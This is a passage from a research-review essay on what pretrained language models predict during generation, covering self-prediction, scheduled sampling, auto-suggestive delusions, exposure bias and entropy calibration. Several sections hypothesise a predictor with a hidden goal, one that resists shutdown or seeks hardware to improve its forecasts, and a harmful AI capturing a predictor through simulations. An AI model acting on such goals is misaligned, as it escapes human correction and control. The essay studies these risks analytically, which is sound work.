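Even a model that faithfully continues text as the internet would may not write what people want from it. The internet contains collections of prompts, so the model might continue a prompt as if it were part of one, by writing another instruction. The internet also contains a lot of text by AI systems. Hubinger and colleagues gave text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation, the title "The future of AI". It wrote a short article and attributed it at the end to "an AI writer". When they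 put the byline directly under the title, so that the model had to name the author first, it wrote "Sophia".

They suggest that the model might have come to classify its own output as AI-written while producing it. They also mention that further training might have biased this model toward calling itself an AI, and that articles by AI authors may be more likely to have a byline at the end. Even if the model did recognize AI writing, we couldn't tell whether it was continuing the text as the internet would or predicting itself. It could write that byline in the first case because the internet is full of articles by AI systems, and in the second because it had identified the article as its own.

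Developers could try to keep the model from detecting that it wrote the prefix. For example, they could label every training document with a date and web address and label prompts similarly, or use a second model to filter out prompts that look artificial. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that such methods would work reliably, because they expect artificial text to be easier to detect than to disguise.

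### One physical process or any stream that fits

Whether a model continues text the way the internet would also depends on how the model represents the process that collected its data. Hubinger and colleagues compare this process to a camera and describe two ways a model might represent it. The model might represent a specific physical process, such as "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022". Some details may be uncertain, but the model considers only processes that physically exist. Alternatively, the model might treat the origin of its data as an unknown to infer and consider any stream of data that fits the data so far. Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method that cannot be run in practice, works this second way. It considers every computable process that could have produced the data and gives more weight to simpler ones.

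A model of the second kind could easily end up predicting itself. A conversation with a user is also a stream of text, and if it resembles the training data closely enough, the model may treat it as the text to predict. Hubinger and colleagues raise this possibility for text that a model processes after training.

Their larger worry is about simulations. Suppose the model considers the hypothesis that its training text came from a computer simulation of the world, and that the simulation reproduces the text exactly. By Bayes' rule,

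$$\frac{P(\text{simulated}\mid\text{text})}{P(\text{physical}\mid\text{text})} \;=\; \frac{P(\text{text}\mid\text{simulated})}{P(\text{text}\mid\text{physical})}\;\times\;\frac{P(\text{simulated})}{P(\text{physical})}$$

The two hypotheses predict the text equally well, so the first fraction on the right is 1. Training therefore leaves the odds unchanged, and more training text of the same kind won't change them either.

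The two hypotheses can still give different predictions about what comes next, because whoever runs a simulation can change it at any time. If the model gives the simulation a probability of 0.3, then 30% of its forecast depends on what it expects the simulation's operators to do. Hubinger and colleagues call this anthropic capture, after anthropic reasoning, which concerns what observers should infer from the fact that they are the ones observing. They imagine a future AI with harmful aims running a great many simulations of the predictor. The predictor might then conclude that it is probably in one of them, and the AI could influence its forecasts by deciding what happens in the simulations.

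An unusual prompt could have a similar effect on a model that initially assigned a low probability to being in a simulation. Suppose the odds of a simulation start at 1 to 10,000. The prompt describes an event with a one in a million chance in the physical world, but a one in a hundred chance in a simulation, where someone might have arranged it. The event is 10,000 times more likely in the simulation, so the odds become even. Prompts about very improbable events, such as a lucky result from a random number generator, therefore carry a risk that prompts about ordinary events don't.

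A model that considers only one physical process avoids all this, because a simulated website isn't one of the websites it is predicting. But Hubinger and colleagues suspect that the simplest predictor would consider any stream that fits, since it needs no built-in description of a particular process. They argue that a network that searches very broadly for explanations would include the simulation hypothesis as a side effect, even though the hypothesis takes up capacity and never helps in training. They suggest making data collection as simple as possible, so that a model needs less information to specify it, but they expect that confidence about what the model is predicting would require tools for inspecting the network's internal computations.

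This argument is speculative. It depends on what counts as simple for a real network, which is hard to know. It also assumes that the network does something close to a general search over explanations, which a network with limited capacity might not do.

### A model that pursues nothing

So far we have assumed that a forecast must refer to something during generation. A good objection is that if a model only computes conditional probabilities, its forecasts don't need to refer to anything.

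A network returns probabilities for every prefix, including those that no file contains. Similarly, a line fitted to rainfall records from 1950 to 2020 has a value for 2035, and people need to measure that year's rain only if they want to grade the line. A model can likewise write when there is no correct next token, though the lack of one is a problem for anyone who wants to grade its writing.

Pretraining also gives us little reason to think that a model is anything more than such a function, because training never scores a forecast by its consequences. By contrast, when a chess program is trained by rewarding wins, a move gets credit for a win that comes twenty moves later, so the program learns to choose moves for what they lead to. If a language model valued accuracy in this way, we would expect it to steer toward text that is easy to predict and to resist shutdown, since both would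 help it predict well, but pretraining rewards neither behavior.

Researchers who defend this view compare a language model to a law of physics. The law determines how one state of the world follows from another, and nobody thinks it cares about getting the next state right. The world it governs contains people with goals, and a model's text can likewise contain characters whose goals aren't the model's. On this view, a desire for accuracy is an extra assumption that the facts about pretraining don't require.

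A corrigible system lets people correct it and shut it down. The essay *Using predictors in corrigible systems* describes an ideal predictor whose goals don't extend beyond the next token. We could describe this predictor as maximizing a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, but the function would rank only the possible forecasts for each prefix, with no term for the off switch or anything that happens later. Each prefix would have one best forecast, and changing it to bring about some later event would make it worse. A hidden goal would therefore show up as a bias in the model's forecasts.

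The essay proposes a test for such biases. An experimenter cuts existing texts in half and has the model write a new second half for each. A program then scores the original and new versions with many reward functions, each representing a goal the model might have. If the model's versions consistently score higher than the originals on one function, the model may be pursuing that goal.

Low log loss could be one of these goals. If a model's forecasts matched human writing exactly, its average loss would be the same on its own text as on human text, because both would equal the entropy of human writing. A lower loss on its own text would be only a weak warning sign, because an ordinary error can produce the same difference, as in the earlier example of the 0.7/0.3 forecast. The essay reports no results from the test.

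The reply is convincing for models that just compute forecasts, and nothing about pretraining suggests that they must do more. But the essay assumes that the ideal predictor has one best forecast for each prefix, and explicitly rules out cases where several forecasts are equally valid and the model could choose among them for other reasons. A later section on predictors that predict themselves acknowledges that these cases are a gap in the argument. A predictor that is its own ground truth can choose any forecast "without any expectation of increased loss", and training on finished text never supplies a ground truth for the model's own predictions. The essay leaves open whether the lack of goal-seeking in the rest of training would carry over to these cases. It suggests training on a very large number of them with simple, harmless answers, to see whether the habit would spread.

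The reply also doesn't establish what a loss-valuing predictor would do, because it depends on the model having no goal. Part of it still applies, though. To choose outputs for their effect on the loss, a loss-valuing predictor would need an internal estimate of the loss, and that estimate would also be a function that returns a number for any input. Even without a correct token, the model would act on whatever its estimate measured. Pretraining doesn't determine what that is, just as it doesn't determine the choice among the four rules with equal loss.

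### A goal whose object is missing

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) examines a related problem. An agent's goal may refer to things in its ontology, which is its model of what exists. If the agent adopts a better model that doesn't contain those things, the goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. For example, an agent might want to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If it then learns quantum physics, where atoms aren't clearly defined objects, it is no longer obvious which states it should prefer.

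De Blanc proposes translating the new model into the old one and applying the old goal to the translation. He tried this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent's old model of the corridor has four cells, and its new model has five. A program searched for the translation that best preserved the effects of the agent's moves and what it sees in each cell. The best of ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old middle cells, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The agent should therefore still go to the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models.

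When the corridor in de Blanc's example gets longer, it still has a right end. A predictor that values low loss has a harder problem when it moves from training to generation, because nothing during generation matches the old target in every respect. The sampled token comes next, as the old target did, but its probabilities depend on the forecast. Another candidate is the token that a file would have contained, which doesn't depend on the forecast but doesn't exist. De Blanc's method compares the effects of actions, so it would count the sample's dependence on the forecast as a mismatch, but it can't match the old target to something absent from the new model.

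De Blanc also considers defining a goal entirely in terms of the agent's inputs, since the set of possible inputs stays the same when the agent's model of the world changes. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI does this by maximizing the values it receives through a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build agents usually care about the world, not the reward signal. A pretrained language model couldn't use this solution because the loss was never one of its inputs.

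Hubinger and colleagues address the missing target by adding a condition to the goal. They describe a loss-minimizing agent as tracking which data points are in the training set, "conditional on being in training", and explain that without the condition the target isn't well defined in deployment. With it, the agent can still predict what the next token would be if this were training. But the condition was true of every token the model saw in pretraining, so including it in the goal would not have changed the loss.

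## Scoring the model against its training text

A predictor whose goal includes the condition "if this were training" still has a target while it writes, which is the token that would come next in the training text. Once the model writes something new, it matters whether "the training text" means the corpus, which is the actual collection of files used in training, or the data distribution, which is the probability that the data-collection process would produce any given text.

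### The corpus and the distribution behind it

Suppose the corpus contains "So long and thanks for" 400 times, and *all* comes next in 390 of them. A forecast of 97.5% for *all* matches the corpus exactly. Longer prefixes appear less often, and after the model has written a few sentences of its own, the prefix usually doesn't appear in the corpus at all. The corpus then has no next token to score the forecast against, so the log loss is undefined. In that case, scoring against the corpus is no more useful as a guide to writing than scoring against the model's own samples, which makes every forecast accurate.

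The data distribution does better, because it also covers texts that could have entered the corpus and didn't. Hubinger and colleagues describe prompting a model as sampling from "the counterfactual world in which those tokens make it into the training set". The target is then an ordinary conditional probability:

$$p(w \mid \text{prefix}) \;=\; \frac{P(\text{prefix followed by } w)}{P(\text{prefix})}$$

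This counterfactual includes whatever would have produced the prefix. Hubinger and colleagues gave text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model with further training after pretraining, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". It wrote that there is no single solution. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the title (ARC is a research group that works on alignment), it wrote an introduction claiming to present a full solution. Both are sensible predictions of how the document would continue, because an article with that title probably wouldn't contain a solution, while a technical report with that title would at least claim to contain one.

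The fraction becomes unreliable when its denominator, the probability of the prefix, is tiny. Suppose the model's output has drifted into "the the carburetor geese of of". No author would write this on purpose, so its probability comes from unusual sources of text, such as a corrupted scan, a page of spam, or a broken text generator. Each source suggests a different next token. The right forecast depends on how likely each source is to have produced the prefix relative to the others. These probabilities are all very small, and training offers little evidence about how they compare. If no source could have produced the prefix, the fraction is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

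Even when a passage is fluent, the training text may not determine what should come next. Hubinger and colleagues asked text-davinci-002 to judge whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, but it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. The text that would follow an article from 2050 depends on whether the data-collection process could ever have gathered an article from that year, and the training text doesn't establish when collection stops.

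The model's own beliefs about where text comes from can't supply a standard for judging its forecasts, even if they always make the counterfactual clear. Hubinger and colleagues treat these alternative worlds as worlds in the model's beliefs, which explains how a model can produce a forecast for any prefix. But if those beliefs also determine the correct answer, the forecast is again scored against itself. The data distribution is an outside standard only as far as facts about real writers and websites determine what would have come next.

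### Real next tokens after self-written prefixes

A developer might try to avoid the counterfactual by pairing prefixes the model wrote with next tokens from real files. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed this as a cure for exposure bias. At each position in a training text, their program keeps the file's token in the prefix with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise substitutes a token from the network's own forecast. The network then forecasts the next token, and the program scores that forecast against the file's token at that position. Training begins with $\varepsilon = 1$, which is teacher forcing, and $\varepsilon$ then falls gradually. One of their schedules is $\varepsilon_i = k/(k + e^{i/k})$, where $i$ counts training steps and $k$ sets how quickly $\varepsilon$ falls.

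The method raised the score for overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6 on a standard image-captioning test, and an entry using it won a 2015 captioning competition. But when the program always substituted the network's own tokens, the score fell to 11.2. Bengio and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of learning the task that way.

Huszár (2015), in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*, found a fault in the objective itself. An objective is proper if the true distribution gets the best possible score, and he proved that this one is improper. Take texts of two tokens, with $P$ for the distribution of the files and $Q$ for the model. With unlimited data, scheduled sampling minimizes

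$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_1\|Q_1) + \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_1} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{2|z}\|Q_{2|z}) + (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q_1} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_2\|Q_{2|z})$$

Here $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the overall frequencies of first and second tokens, and $P_{2|z}$ is the distribution of the second token after a first token $z$. The last term covers the cases where the program has replaced the first token. Because the replacement comes from the model, it carries no information about which file the program is reading, so the file's second token follows its overall frequency $P_2$ whatever the replacement was. At $\varepsilon = 0$ only the first and last terms remain. Both are zero when the model matches the frequencies of first tokens and predicts $P_2$ for the second token regardless of the first. The true distribution scores worse than this unless the two tokens are independent.

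Suppose half the files contain "ab" and half contain "ba". A model that has learned the pattern starts with either letter and then writes the other. Suppose also that the program replaces the first letter of every file with one drawn from the model. If the file contains "ab" and the program draws "b", the model assigns probability 1 to "a" as the next letter. The file has "b" there, so the loss is infinite. A mismatch like this happens half the time. A model that assigns probability 0.5 to each letter, whatever came before, has a loss of 0.693 nats at this step and is the best model under the objective. When it generates text, it produces "aa" or "bb" half the time, although neither occurs in the data.

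Replacing only some of the first letters does less damage. The best forecast then gives the opposite letter probability $(1+\varepsilon)/2$, so replacing half of the first letters makes "aa" and "bb" together a quarter of the output. Huszár argues that the objective pushes a model to learn which tokens are common at each position and to ignore the prefix. He suspects the captioning system did well because its training stopped long before reaching that point.

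The file's next token followed the file's prefix, not the model's. To correct this mismatch, the program could look for a file that begins with what the model wrote. If the model wrote "b", the program would take "ba" and score the forecast on "a". This restores the correct forecast in the example and amounts to scoring against the data distribution. Long prefixes would rarely have a matching file. Matching can mislead even when there are plenty of files, because the people who wrote them may have known something that the text doesn't show.

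### A guess that looks like knowledge

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, imagine an expert trader who can tell whether a stock is about to rise or fall. She buys before a rise, sells before a fall, and always makes a profit. A model learns from records of her trades and their results, which don't include how she knew what the stock would do. The model correctly predicts a 50% chance that she buys and a 100% chance that she profits after either action.

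Then the model trades by sampling an action from its forecast. It buys at random and still forecasts with certainty that it will profit, although half of these trades will lose money. The certainty is unjustified because a random purchase, unlike the trader's, is not evidence that the stock will rise.

This error is called an auto-suggestive delusion, and Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, trace it to conditioning on the wrong thing. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ what happens afterwards. If an informed person acted, then

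$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

If the model chose $a$ without knowing $\theta$, the middle factor has to go:

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an action set from outside the process that generated the data. The model may still learn from the action's consequences, but not from the fact that it took the action.

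Douglas and colleagues give a language-model version. A user asks about a research paper, and the model can't identify its author, so it samples "Maxwell". The name is now in the prefix, where it looks like a name written by somebody who had read the paper. Suppose there are four equally likely authors, and people who name the author are right 97% of the time and name each of the others 1% of the time. The probability that Maxwell wrote the paper is then 97% if a person wrote the name, but should still be 25% if the model guessed it. A model that treats its guess like a person's statement will go on to discuss Maxwell's other work with confidence.

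Ortega and colleagues show how such an error can reinforce itself. In their example, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A fairly skilled player picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model that imitates this player starts by giving each machine a 20% probability of being the best. Suppose it chooses machine 3. If it treats that choice as if the player had made it, its probability that machine 3 is the best rises to 60% before it has seen any payout, and the chance that it picks machine 3 again rises from 20% to 40%.

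The paper reports three runs of twenty rounds for each method. When the model's own choices counted as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one run it played machine 3 nineteen times and won only five rounds. When its choices were treated as interventions, it tried more machines early on and had moved to the best one by the end of all three runs. Three runs are more an illustration than an experiment, but the 60% figure follows directly from the assumptions.

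Whether the deluded forecasts are mistakes depends on what they are scored against. In the trader's records, a profit always follows a purchase, and a page that names Maxwell as the author probably continues to treat him as the author. The forecasts are therefore correct when scored against the data distribution, and wrong only about the market and the paper. Douglas and colleagues point out that a larger model with more data of the same kind would have the same problem, since the model already predicts its data well. A loss-valuing predictor that aims to match the data distribution would have no reason to correct its delusions, even if it could recognize them.

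Ortega and colleagues describe a form of training that would correct them. The model writes a token, and an expert who knows the hidden fact then says what she would have written there. The program scores the model on her answer but leaves the model's token in the prefix. This provides a target for a prefix the model wrote, but it requires the expert to be present. A stored file can't replace her, because its author's later words followed the author's own earlier words, not the model's. A file that happens to match the model's words doesn't help either, because its author may have known a different hidden fact when writing them. Ortega and colleagues add that this would remain true even if the data contained every possible sequence.

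Douglas and colleagues measured a delusion in a small transformer trained to open a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five changed from game to game. The experts in the training data knew the full code, so they always opened the lock on the first try. The model could learn the ten fixed settings but not the other five, and it also learned that a lock opens once the switches are set. The divergence between its forecast that the lock would open and the true probability was 1.386. Retraining the model on its own games reduced this to 0.177.

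It's harder to say how much auto-suggestion contributes to large language models' false statements. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the rest of the text reveals the hidden fact, for example when a user has pasted in the title page. Human writing also contains guesses, and a model can learn that people who write "possibly Maxwell" are less reliable than people who write "Maxwell". Douglas and colleagues leave tests on full-scale language models to future work.

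### Forecasting its own moves as another player's

A model can make a similar mistake about the future by forecasting its own later tokens as if someone else would write them. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence and illustrate it with a card game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses.

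The training data come from players who choose at random, so each of the eight sequences has a probability of 1/8. The probability of starting with a diamond and winning is 1/8, since only one sequence does it. The probability of starting with a heart and winning is $4/8 \times 1/2 = 1/4$. Among winners, then,

$$P(\text{diamond first}\mid\text{win}) = \frac{1/8}{1/8 + 1/4} = \frac13, \qquad P(\text{heart first}\mid\text{win}) = \frac23$$

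Now an operator asks the model to play as a winner would, by putting a marker for a win at the start of the prefix. The model opens with a heart two-thirds of the time, which perfectly forecasts the winning players in the data but is poor play. If it opened with a diamond, it would always win, because it would choose diamonds in the remaining rounds, as every winner in the data who opened that way did. But its first forecast reflects random players, who follow an opening diamond with two more only a quarter of the time. The model wins 2/3 of its games on average, compared with 3/8 for random players and every game for a player who always chooses diamonds.

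The model's opening would be right if one of the random players were going to finish the game. The equivalent in text would be a model that avoids starting a difficult proof because most people who start one get it wrong, even when the model would finish it correctly. The model's loss against the data distribution is already as low as it can be, so the mistake, as with the stock trader, is using a good forecast about the data as a plan.

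### Measuring error without the true next token

The examples so far have known answers because somebody invented the rules. Nobody knows the true probabilities for ordinary writing, so researchers have to replace them or find a comparison that doesn't need them.

In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia and had it write a new corpus of about the same size. They then trained a 4-layer transformer on that corpus. Because the large model had written the corpus, its predictions were the true probabilities for the small model's training data. Unlike a human author, it could also give probabilities after any prefix, including prefixes that the small model had written.

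He and colleagues measured how far the small model's predictions were from the large model's, first after prefixes written by the small model and then after prefixes written by the large one. Exposure bias would make the first distance larger. The ratio of the first distance to the second was about 1.01 to 1.03 on one measure of distance and even closer to 1 on another, and it didn't grow as the prefixes lengthened from 20 words to 60. When they shuffled the words of the large model's prefixes, the ratio rose to about 1.88, so the test could detect a badly disturbed prefix.

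They also had the model continue from a shuffled prefix, and the damage faded as it wrote. They call this self-recovery and suggest that it keeps errors from accumulating. Human raters scored the 16-layer model's continuations on a scale from 0 to 5. Its continuations of human prefixes scored only 0.02 to 0.04 points higher in quality than its continuations of prefixes it had written itself. For consistency with the preceding text, the difference was 0.11 to 0.13 points.

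These results seem to conflict with the roughly 39% extra error that Arora et al. found in GPT-2, but they added up the error over texts of up to 512 tokens, and their stand-in for the truth wasn't the source of the training data. He et al. compared forecasts at single positions after much shorter prefixes. Their finding that errors don't accumulate is good evidence about roughly the first hundred words from small models that are now old.

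A low ratio also doesn't mean the model writes well. He et al. concede that a model that ignores its prefix would pass their test, because changing the prefix can't make its output worse. In the "ab" and "ba" example, the best model under full replacement ignores its prefix.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared a model's average log loss on the human text in the files with the entropy of its forecasts while it generates. Neither quantity requires the true probabilities, so they needed no stand-in for them. The two quantities would be equal for a perfect forecaster of human writing. For the earlier 0.7/0.3 forecast of an even split, the entropy is 0.169 nats below the log loss, which shows that the forecast is too confident.

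They tested four families of openly released models, from about 0.4 billion to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles, short stories and programming solutions. Each model continued 5,000 openings from each collection, with samples of at most 1,024 tokens. The log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly from the beginning of a passage to the end. The entropy of the models' own writing started near that loss and rose. Without further training or altered sampling, the models' predictions became less certain and their text less coherent as it got longer.

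Larger models were hardly better on prose. In the newer families, the gap shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.13 for articles and stories, and −0.35 for code. In the older families, the exponents were about 0 for prose and −0.2 for code. Cao and colleagues calculate that with an exponent of −0.10, making the gap ten times smaller would take ten billion times as much data.

Their explanation starts from rare tokens. A model has to give some probability to items it saw only once in training, and if it samples one, it has little training data on what should follow. Suppose the frequency of the $i$-th most common item is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$. Then the chance of drawing an item seen only once falls as $m^{1/\alpha - 1}$, where $m$ is the amount of training data. For code, $\alpha$ is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −1/3. For prose, it's about 1, which gives an exponent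 near zero, because more data keeps bringing in new rare items. These predictions match the measured exponents fairly closely, but the comparison covers only three collections of text.

The pretrained models had an unusually high loss on their own writing, whereas a model that preferred text it can predict should have an unusually low one. Lowering the temperature or training a model to follow instructions reduced the entropy but also raised the log loss on human text. The largest instruction-trained models had too little entropy, which agrees with what Li and colleagues found for models trained on human preferences.

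Having entropy equal to log loss is still a weaker condition than accuracy. The model that writes "aa", "ab", "ba" and "bb" equally often has an entropy of 1.386 nats per text, and its log loss on files containing "ab" and "ba" is exactly the same. It passes this test and the test for exposure bias, even though half of what it writes never occurs in the data.

Cao and colleagues also prove that a developer could in principle remove the gap without raising the log loss. The method changes each candidate token's probability according to how uncertain the rest of the passage would be after it:

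$$q_{\text{new}}(w) \;\propto\; \exp\{(1+\alpha)\ln q(w) - \alpha\, H(\text{rest}\mid w)\}$$

In this formula $\alpha$ is an adjustable weight, unrelated to the exponent for rare items. In the earlier choice between the openings "Monday, Tuesday," and "The coin came up", the next word is certain after the first and a coin flip after the second. If the model starts at 50% for each, $\alpha = 1$ raises the predictable opening to 67%. The method picks the $\alpha$ that gives the lowest log loss on human text, so it favours predictable text only when that fits human text better. If people use the two openings equally often, the best $\alpha$ is zero and nothing changes. The proof assumes that a network can learn to predict the remaining entropy accurately. The full procedure isn't practical, because it would need a separate predictor for every candidate token at every step.

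### Incentives when the answer lies in the past

A predictor that values low loss, when scored against its training text, can't change which predictions are correct. What an author wrote in 2019 is settled, and so is what she would have written after a different sentence, to the extent that there is a fact about it. Making a forecast more confident or publishing it doesn't make it more likely to be right. The predictor therefore has no motive to influence people or events so that its forecasts come true.

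It can still influence which forecasts it has to make, because each sample becomes part of the next prefix. Take the same two openings again, and suppose people use them equally often. Let $a$ be the probability that the predictor gives to "Monday, Tuesday,". If it minimizes its total loss over the passage, scored against the data distribution, it minimizes

$$-\tfrac12\ln a - \tfrac12\ln(1-a) + (1-a)\times 0.693$$

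The loss is lowest, at 0.983 nats, when $a$ is about 0.66. The honest forecast of 0.5 gives a loss of 1.040 nats. A predictor scored on its own samples would always produce the easy opening and have zero loss. Here the human openings limit the distortion, because the loss grows without bound as $a$ approaches 1. A myopic predictor would stay at 0.5 because it does not account for the later forecasts.

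Better forecasts also require computation. A page in the corpus might give a very large number and then its two prime factors. The number determines the digits of the factors, but a predictor that can't factor it can do little better than give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 2.303 nats per digit. With enough computing power, it could reduce that loss to zero. Much of a predictor's excess loss might be of this kind, since predicting what an informed author would say next can require working out what the author knew.

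So a fixed answer doesn't remove the incentive to acquire resources. Extra hardware can't improve the model's current forecast, because the network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, but it could improve later ones. Only a predictor that optimizes for the accuracy of its later forecasts has a reason to seek more hardware. Hubinger and colleagues say that a myopic predictor would never "turn the world into a supercomputer to use for making good predictions", except when predicting an agent that would do so.

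A predictor can reduce only its excess loss, because computation can't reduce the entropy of the text. The motive could still be harmful in a predictor that values nothing else, since it would have no reason to forgo even a small improvement. The resources it would seek also depend on whether it is aiming at the corpus or at the data distribution. A predictor aiming at the corpus could stop once it had a copy of the files, since it could look up every next token in them. One aiming at the data distribution would still have to work out what people would have written after prefixes that no file contains, and more computing power and more records of the past could keep improving those forecasts for a long time.

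## Scoring the model against future text and real-world outcomes

When a predictor is scored against its training text, the correct answers already exist, or would exist if some author had written a little more. It could instead be scored against text that people have not yet written. For example, *The New York Times* will presumably publish a front page on 1 March 2030, and anyone who keeps a model's forecast of that page can score it that morning.

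What they can score is the forecast, not the page the model wrote. Suppose the real headline begins "Senate votes" and the model's version begins "House votes". After the first token the two pages have different prefixes, so the model's later forecasts have no counterpart in the newspaper. But a program can feed the real page to the model one token at a time, as in teacher forcing, and add up the losses. If $Q$ is the probability the model gives to a whole page of $n$ tokens, then

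$$-\ln Q(w_1,\dots,w_n) \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\ln q(w_i \mid w_{<i})$$

This scores the distribution from which the model sampled its page, and it works because a real page eventually exists. Most generated text isn't a forecast of any particular document, so no real document will appear to score it against. A corpus collected in 2030 probably won't contain the model's prefixes, just as one from 2020 doesn't, unless someone publishes the model's output and a scraper collects it. The next token in the corpus would then be the one the model sampled.

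### The future or a counterfactual present

Suppose a prompt contains the name of an online forum and the date 2050. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways a model could continue it. The model could work out how the world might develop by 2050 and predict what people will post then. Or it could predict a page written in the present but dated 2050, which would most likely be fiction. Both approaches fit the training text. If collection stopped in 2022, every page with a later date was written in 2022 or earlier.

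The forecast then depends on the model's estimate of when data collection stopped. Suppose one page in 10,000 is fiction dated 2050, and the model assigns a 1% chance to collection continuing until 2050, in which case 2% of all pages come from that year. The probability that a page is genuine and from 2050 is then $0.01 \times 0.02 = 0.0002$, against 0.0001 for the fiction, so the model should assign a probability of two-thirds to the prompt being genuine. If the chance of continued collection is only one in 10,000, that probability falls to about 2%.

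Hubinger and colleagues think a model could plausibly have the idea of future data, because pretraining text comes from many different dates and developers sometimes take a model pretrained on data from 2021 and train it further on data from 2022. But their best guess in January 2023 was that the models of the time mostly wrote from a counterfactual present. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for its own period even when the prompt set the text in the future. Text-davinci-002 tended to reject newspaper articles dated after 2022, which they read as weak evidence that it treated such articles as fiction.

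That evidence was weak for another reason too. The same model accepted an article about Democrats doing well in the midterms dated to an odd-numbered year, when there are no midterms, and an article about snow in New York dated July. A model that handles dates this badly might reject an article dated 2050 for reasons unrelated to the future. Hubinger and colleagues also removed an earlier example in which a future date seemed to improve a model's answer, because further tests convinced them that the effect wasn't clearly real. These results all come from models several generations old, so they are little evidence of how a model from 2026 treats dates.

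Hubinger and colleagues suggest two ways to make a model predict the future. One is to train on text in chronological order, so that each new file is later than everything the model has already trained on. Long time gaps between files would leave few training examples, while with short gaps the model may learn to predict the next minute but not the next decade. The other way is to label text with its date and web address, which they also considered for making artificial prompts look real. If a prompt were labeled with a future date, the model would be less likely to treat it as a present-day page made to look like a future one. This works only if the model doesn't learn that labels may be false, so they want developers to commit to never mislabeling anything in training.

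It isn't clear that anyone should want a model to predict future text. Text from 2050 might include the output of powerful AI systems with harmful aims, and an accurate forecast would reproduce it. A model restricted to predicting present-day text avoids this, but it can't show abilities that no present-day author has. Also, if it is given a complete solution to a famous open problem, dated this year, it has to infer how the solution could exist now, and one possible explanation is that a hidden superintelligence wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues are undecided about which kind of model is better.

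### Whose text counts as human

Predicting future human text requires a rule for which text counts as human. This was rarely a problem in a corpus from 2015, but now a person may type a sentence, accept one that a model suggested, or post a page of model output after correcting two words. The right prediction of "what a human author would write next" can therefore depend on whether "write" means typing the text or approving and publishing it.

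Suppose, as before, that human writers follow a prefix with A and B equally often, and that AI assistants follow it with A 90% of the time. If assistants write half of all text, A comes next in 70% of the files. The forecast of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, which had an excess loss of 0.087 nats on human writers, now matches the files exactly. A predictor meant to match whatever text is collected should therefore give A a probability of 0.7, while one meant to match human authors should stay at 0.5.

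Hubinger and colleagues would like a model to predict humans who work in the absence of AI, now or in the future. That target becomes harder to observe each year because people pick up phrases and opinions from the assistants they use. Even sentences typed by hand no longer show what people would have written without assistants, so the target is again counterfactual, as it was for training text.

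Model-written text in the corpus may also change how a model represents itself. Suppose a network is pretrained on a passage that an earlier language model wrote. The two networks probably have similar designs and training data, so they tend to continue a passage in similar ways. The new network could therefore predict the old one's text partly from how it would continue the passage itself, which takes less computation than modeling an unfamiliar human author. To use this shortcut, it has to detect that a language model wrote the passage. The more such text the corpus contains, the more pretraining favors both this detection and some internal representation of how language models write.

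But the network can only learn about a predecessor this way, because it hasn't written anything when pretraining begins, so none of the files can contain its own samples. Suppose its predecessor wrote A 80% of the time. The network learns to forecast 0.8 for A in passages it classifies as AI-written. When it later writes a passage of its own, it classifies that as AI-written too and again forecasts 0.8. The program samples from this forecast, so the network also writes A 80% of the time. The forecast is equally accurate for the predecessor's text and the network's own, so even a corpus full of AI writing wouldn't determine which of the two the network is predicting.

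This argument follows from how pretraining works, and it doesn't tell us how much real networks rely on the shortcut. It also stops applying in post-training, where developers often do train a model on its own samples. (Training on large amounts of model-written text can degrade a model as well, which is a separate problem with its own experiments.)

### A reply that no human was going to write

The counterfactual about how a text would have continued is weakest when a chatbot answers a question. A chat is a document with labeled turns, in which the user writes one turn and the model completes the assistant's turn. When the model continues half a sentence by Douglas Adams, we can ask how Adams would have finished it. But when a user asks a chatbot for help with a tax form, no person was about to write the reply, because the user addressed the question to a machine.

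Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a language model as simulating how a character called the Assistant would respond. According to the paper, a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training draws out and refines one of them. On this account, an assistant's forecast refers to what the character would say. Asking what the Assistant would say is no stranger than asking what Sherlock Holmes would say, provided that somebody has established what the Assistant is like.

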